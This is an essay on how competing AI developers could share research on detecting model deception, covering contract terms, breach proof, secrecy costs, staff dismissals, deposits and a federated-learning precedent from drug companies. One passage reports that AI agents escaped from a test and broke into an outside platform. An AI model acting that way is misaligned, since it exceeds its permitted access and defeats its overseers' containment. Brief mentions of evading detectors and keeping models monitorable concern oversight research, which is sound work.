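Suppose Firms A, B and C agree to pool their research on detecting deception. Their agreement would probably need at least seven clauses.

| Clause | What the firms might agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as confidential | Everything a member submits to the pool, except what the recipient already knew, discovers alone or reads in a public paper | A firm may have no proof of what it already knew |
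| Permitted uses | Making models safer and doing more safety research | The same engineers may also work on products |
| Who may see it | Named safety researchers, with a record of who opens each document | A finding does little good until product engineers act on it |
| What staff may keep in memory (the residuals clause) | Staff may use general ideas they happen to remember, but may not memorise documents on purpose | A research finding often is a general idea |
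| Ownership of improvements | Whoever makes an improvement owns it, and the others may use it free for safety | Firms may avoid improving findings if rivals will benefit |
| Publication | Any member may propose to publish, and the others have 60 days to object on listed grounds | A member may object to protect its lead |
| Duration | Members keep each finding secret for a year or two, even if they leave | A short period rewards firms that wait outside, and a long one keeps useful safety work from everyone else |

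The firms could vary these terms with the sensitivity of the finding. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for government AI safety institutes, which would share some information by default, decide on some case by case, and share the rest only with partners they strongly trust. In a research pool, Firm A could tell every member's safety staff that averaging detectors fail on long inputs, but show its evidence from an unreleased model to only a few named people.

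The residuals clause is likely to cause the most trouble. Companies ask for one because they can't control what their employees remember. It does little harm when the secret is a large data set, since nobody can memorise that. But Firm A's finding might be that a detector should look for the highest-scoring stretch of text instead of averaging the whole input. Firm B's employees could easily remember this, so a broad residuals clause would let Firm B use it for any purpose.

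Without a residuals clause, Firm B could be accused of copying whenever one of its researchers who had read pooled work came up with something similar. Its lawyers might therefore let only a few people read the pooled work, and the findings would go unused, as MCC's did. The firms could compromise by letting staff use what they remember for safety work but not to make models more capable. This rule would be hard to enforce, but honest researchers would at least know what they were allowed to do.

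The improvements clause involves a similar trade-off. Suppose Firm B could use Firm A's finding to build a detector with half as many false alarms. Firm B may not bother if it has to hand over the detector, but if it doesn't have to share anything, Firm A will have helped a rival overtake it. One compromise, based on the division between research and engineering, is for Firm B to explain why its version works better but keep the code.

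### Why is a breach hard to prove?

If Firm B launches a better detector a year after reading Firm A's research, Firm A may suspect that Firm B misused it. But Firm B's researchers could have had the idea themselves, and trade secret law allows independent discovery. These companies hire from the same small group of people, who read the same papers, so such coincidences will happen often.

Members can collect some evidence before a dispute arises. When it joins, each firm could deposit a sealed, dated copy of its research notes with a third party, so that it can later show what it already knew. The pool could also give every member a slightly different version of each document, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the member that received it. These precautions help against someone who leaks a file, but not against someone who explains the idea in conversation.

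Researchers also inevitably carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, which is normal and legal. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe their work before joining OpenAI's safety staff. Tomek Korbak had worked on aligning language models at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misaligned AI.

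In many places an employer can use a non-compete clause to stop people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has treated most such clauses as void since 1872. Since 2024 it has also refused to recognise those signed in other states. California's courts generally won't block a move just because the employee would inevitably draw on old secrets in the new job. The former employer has to show that the person took or used a secret, or is threatening to.

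Theft of secrets is easiest to prove when someone has copied files. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before leaving for a start-up that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Waymo would have had a much weaker case if the engineer had copied nothing and relied only on memory.

Members couldn't safely promise not to hire one another's researchers either. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle employees' claims that the companies had made such promises. A narrow hiring restriction tied to the joint research might be lawful, but it would look bad in a consortium that critics already suspect of being a cartel.

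Members of a pool should therefore expect many of its findings to reach outsiders within a year or two. Confidentiality can give members a head start, and the rules should aim to make it long enough that contributing is worthwhile.

### What does secrecy cost?

When members keep a finding secret, outside researchers can't check it. The evidence that some detectors rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies comes from published papers. If a pool had kept the original detectors secret, Firms B and C might have installed them without anyone looking for that flaw.

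Outside checks are already limited when a company controls the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave information about the incident to the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research. In a letter to the company that September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit". That is an allegation. A pool could limit these checks further, because an outsider might need permission from three companies to see a shared finding.

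Secrecy gives firms a reason to stay in the consortium, but it also leaves other companies' models less safe. If an outside firm has a serious accident because it lacked a detector that members kept secret, the members suffer too. Members should at least exempt urgent warnings from the secrecy rules and send them to every developer.

Staff may also become afraid to raise concerns. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. That August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. A consortium would add another confidentiality agreement to those staff already signed, and rivals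 could complain if they thought someone had broken it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how this can go wrong. The company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was.

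The researchers dispute this, and their letter gives a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he was told that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow what the models are doing. He says that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
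- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information to the press about new types of model that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

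The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide breaches of confidence but also out of ordinary caution, and the messages that could have settled the matter may no longer exist.

Whoever is right, the case is a warning for a consortium, because Balesni's project was close to what its staff would do every day: talk to rivals about safety while leaving out the sensitive parts. If researchers can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will share as little as possible, even when their employer wants them to share more. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A consortium could name the people who may talk to one another, give them a channel that keeps records, and promise a written answer within a few days to anyone who asks whether they may share a borderline result.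 Members could also agree not to punish anyone who used that channel in good faith.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to act on it. It may not use a contract to prevent such reports either, so a consortium's confidentiality agreement couldn't override this right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

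However, the law protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't list outside evaluators or rival companies as permitted recipients of a report, so it probably wouldn't protect conversations like the ones in dispute at OpenAI. A researcher who thought Firm A was hiding a useful finding from the pool probably wouldn't qualify either. The consortium would have to write that protection into its own rules, for instance by letting any member's staff report suspected withholding to an independent officer.

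### Delayed publication

The most promising compromise between secrecy and openness is to publish each finding after a delay. Members would get a head start, and everyone else could eventually use the work and check it.

The delay before members publish their findings has to be long enough to make membership worthwhile. Suppose a finding stays useful for two years and is worth the same amount each month. If members publish after six months, outsiders get three quarters of its value without joining. The club would then need at least five members to be stable, according to the earlier leakage formula. If members wait a year, outsiders get half of the value and three members are enough. A year would also be easier to defend to the public than permanent secrecy.

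A one-year delay before publication would be too long for some findings and too short for others. The firms should disclose a flaw in a detector that companies already use as soon as those companies have fixed it. They should keep a method for evading every known detector secret until there is a defence. They would need to define these exceptions narrowly and let someone independent make the final decision, because a member could otherwise keep any embarrassing result secret by calling it dangerous.

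Dual-use research is the hardest case. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of three competing developers to show that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that publishing dual-use research speeds up everyone's AI development. However, Gan notes that real publication comes late and leaves things out, and that foreign rivals can read it too. The result is therefore a weak reason to publish dual-use findings, but it suggests that long delays also have a drawback, because they preserve the lead that companies are racing for.

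### How can a pool make its members contribute?

The simplest rule gives members access in proportion to what they contribute. If Firm C submits a quarter as many findings as Firm A, it might see only a quarter of the results. But counting findings would reward firms for splitting one result into four notes. Members could instead rate one another's contributions, though each would have a reason to mark its rivals down. Proportional access also withholds research from the firm that may need it most, and an accident at Firm C would hurt everyone.

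Proportional access also does little for the leader, which has the least to learn from the others. Firms B and C could make up the difference to Firm A with money, or with a promise of restraint, as in the bargain between leaders and laggards described earlier. A low minimum contribution with payments would probably work better than rationing knowledge.

A neutral body could also help by holding members' results and releasing them all on the same day, so that no firm would have to publish first and hope the others followed. The body's staff could test each finding on a model that anyone can download, and return to members any report that omits where the method fails. They could also remove engineering details. Nuclear operators and airlines both rely on separate organisations of this general kind.

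*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing information about AI incidents, and suggests anonymising or combining reports to protect the companies that submit them. Anonymising would offer less protection in a pool of three to six firms, where members could often guess whose model a finding came from. A single store of every company's safety research would also attract spies, so the organisation holding it would need security at least as good as its members'.

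Of these rules, only audits could catch a firm that doesn't disclose a project. An auditor with access to Firm A's internal list of safety projects could compare it with the firm's submissions and ask about any gaps. Such access may be becoming more common. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. In early December, the six companies that had signed the White House commitment described earlier agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

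Those auditors will look at safety controls. The companies' pledges are voluntary, the work has no deadline, and Gan points out that the White House commitment sets no penalties. A consortium could have the same auditors check contributions too, but it would have to pay for the work and decide what followed from a bad report. A company might also be much less helpful to an evaluator who had reported it to its rivals.

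A firm's spending on safety research would be easier to audit than what it learns, but spending is a poor guide to results. Gan's model assumes, without measuring it, that a company that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast. A firm could also meet a spending rule without submitting anything useful.

### What should happen to a member that cheats?

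The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully share resources usually start with small punishments. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers, herders and fishers who managed common land and water for generations. In some Japanese villages, guards took a little cash or saké from people they caught breaking the rules of the common forest. Repeat offenders could eventually be ostracized or banished. A small penalty doesn't ruin someone who makes an honest mistake, and it reassures everyone else that someone is checking for violations.

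Graduated sanctions suit a research pool because bad luck can look like cheating, and the mildest punishment that works was also the best choice in the repeated game described earlier. If Firm A shared nothing for two quarters, the consortium could first ask it why in private, then send in an auditor at Firm A's expense, then delay the firm's access to new findings, and finally expel it. But AI companies can hide a finding for years and may think the competition will soon be over, whereas Ostrom's villagers could see a neighbour's animals on the wrong meadow and mostly expected to spend their lives in the village.

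Exit rules deal with firms that leave after collecting everyone else's work. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which is probably too long for AI. Instead, a firm that gave notice could lose access to new findings at once but have to keep contributing for six months, and its duty of confidentiality would continue after that. The consortium should let the firm keep using any safety method already built into its models, since removing the method would make those models more dangerous.

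Penalties imposed after cheating would not deter a company that expected to win the race before they mattered. A forfeitable deposit is stronger in this respect because the company hands over the money before it has a chance to cheat.

Take the two-firm game again, with a payoff of 3 per period if both share, 1 if both withhold and 5 for a firm that withholds alone. Let the discount factor be 0.8, so that each firm values a gain next period at 80% of the same gain now, and suppose that it takes four periods to discover a breach. Sharing is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. A cheat gets 5 for four periods and 1 from then on, which is worth

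5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) + 1 × 0.8⁴/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 14.8 + 2.0 = 16.8

A firm therefore gains 1.8 by cheating. Now suppose that each firm puts down a deposit *D*, which earns enough interest to make up for the wait. A firm loses its deposit when the others discover its breach, four periods later, so when it decides whether to cheat, the loss is worth only 0.8⁴*D*, or about 0.41*D*. The deposit removes the gain if 0.41*D* is at least 1.8, so *D* must be at least about 4.4.

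If the consortium kept the deposits permanently and paid no interest on them, an honest firm would lose its deposit just as a cheating firm would, so the deposit would not deter cheating.

The size of the deposit depends heavily on how quickly members discover cheating.

| Periods before discovery | Value of cheating (sharing is worth 15) | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8 | None |
| 4 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
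| 5 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 21.6 | 39.6 |

A longer delay makes cheating more profitable and makes the loss of the deposit seem more distant, so the required deposit grows quickly. An auditor who cut the delay from eight periods to four would reduce it by almost 90%. If the consortium could prove only half of the breaches it noticed, it would need a deposit of 8.8 instead of 4.4. It could lower its standard of proof, but then honest firms would sometimes lose their deposits and might refuse to join.

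If each unit in the example is worth $50 million, a deposit of 4.4 is about $220 million, which the largest developers could easily afford. But if a finding gave its owner such a lead in the race that withholding alone were worth 50 per period instead of 5, the deposit would have to be about 329, or more than $16 billion. Deposits could therefore protect the exchange of ordinary findings, but probably not of the few results that a company thinks could decide the race.

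### How rival drug companies trained models together

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies in a project called MELLODDY learned from one another's data without seeing it, by jointly training models to predict such things as whether a molecule would be toxic. Each company had decades of experimental results on how molecules behave, most of them unpatented and all of them trade secrets.

They used federated learning, in which the data stays with its owner. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how it worked:

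1. Each company put its data into a common format and removed the names of its experiments.
2. Each calculated how the shared model would have to change to fit its own data better. This calculation is called an update.
3. Each encrypted its update and sent it to a central server, which added the ten updates together without being able to read them.
4. The companies decrypted the total, changed the model accordingly and began another round.

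All ten companies trained the main part of the model, the trunk. Each company also had a part it never shared, the head, which made predictions about that company's experiments.

A small example shows how a server can add up numbers that it can't read. Firms A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 8, the three firms send these numbers:

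- Firm A sends 2 + 40 + 17 = 59.
- Firm B sends 5 − 40 + 8 = −27.
- Firm C sends −1 − 17 − 8 = −26.

The server can't work out any firm's update from these numbers, but they add up to 6, the same as 2 + 5 − 1. In MELLODDY, every company added another secret number, so the server couldn't read the total either.

This secrecy was necessary because updates can reveal the data behind them. When the researchers examined one company's update on its own, they could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a molecule was in its data. A member could still run the same test on the combined update, but it wouldn't know which company had used the molecule. That protection fails if one company leaves. In the example, if Firm C left and the total rose from 6 to 7, the others would know that Firm C's number had been −1. Real updates change every round, which makes this inference harder, but Oldenhof and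 colleagues still suggest letting members join or leave only in groups.

An outside security firm also audited the software platform, each company's own experts examined the code, and at least three companies had to review every later change.

All ten companies ended up with better models than they could have trained alone, but the improvements were modest. The typical joint model closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% of the gap in estimating the strength of the effect. According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A model that scored 0.70 would have risen to about 0.71. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by 10%, or 12% according to that review. *MELLODDY*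 (2022), the project's paper on its results, reports markedly larger gains on tests of drug safety and of how the body processes a drug.

MELLODDY protected secrets better than it rewarded contributions. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan said that companies that put in a lot of data didn't get much out, while those that put in a little got more. The encryption made this harder to correct because it hid how useful each company's updates were. Economists would measure each company's contribution by its Shapley value, the average improvement it brings when it joins every possible group of the others. But ten companies can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and calculating the exact values would require training a model for almost every group.

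Eli Lilly tries to avoid the problem in a later scheme, TuneLab, by choosing its partners carefully. Other companies can use some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50, after interviews that covered the quality of their science.

### Could the same method work for AI safety?

Federated learning could help AI companies build some kinds of safety detector without pooling their data. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tests a detector for unsafe behaviour among AI agents, with the training data divided between several owners. It scored 0.998, 0.673, 0.797 and 0.589 on four kinds of data, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A version trained with all the data in one place scored 0.998, 0.662, 0.798 and 0.619.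 Keeping the data private therefore lowered the score by at most 0.03, but neither version was reliable on all four kinds.

However, the method needs data in a common form. MELLODDY's members could all describe molecules in the same way, but Firm A's deception probe reads the numbers inside its own model, and those numbers mean something different inside Firm B's. The firms could more easily train a joint detector that reads ordinary text or records of what agents did.

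A pool of three AI companies would also give its members less protection than MELLODDY's pool of ten. If Firm A learned that another member had trained on a particular jailbreak, it would have only two suspects instead of nine. MELLODDY's designers also assumed that members had little reason to feed in bad data, because each needed a good model for itself. But an AI company that already had a better detector of its own could spoil the shared one and lose little.

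More fundamentally, federated learning produces a trained model without explaining why it works. Firms B and C could get a better detector and still not know when Firm A's method fails. Federated learning is therefore a form of joint engineering, which could supplement a research pool but not replace one. That may also make it easier to arrange. The self-driving car engineers Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed thought "untrusted collaborations" were more likely when nobody had to hand over data first.

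Drug companies have also shared safety information more directly. In eTRANSAFE, another European project, they pooled more than 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. AI companies could make the same distinction by directly sharing findings about why detectors fail and using cryptography only for user traffic and proprietary training examples.

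Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, now thinks it might be better for companies to generate new data together and publish it than to build more complex federated systems. Joint data generation could suit deception research particularly well, because reliably labelled examples are scarce. If Firms A, B and C paid for a large set of such examples and published it, none of them would have to reveal a secret, and outside researchers could use it to test everyone's detectors.
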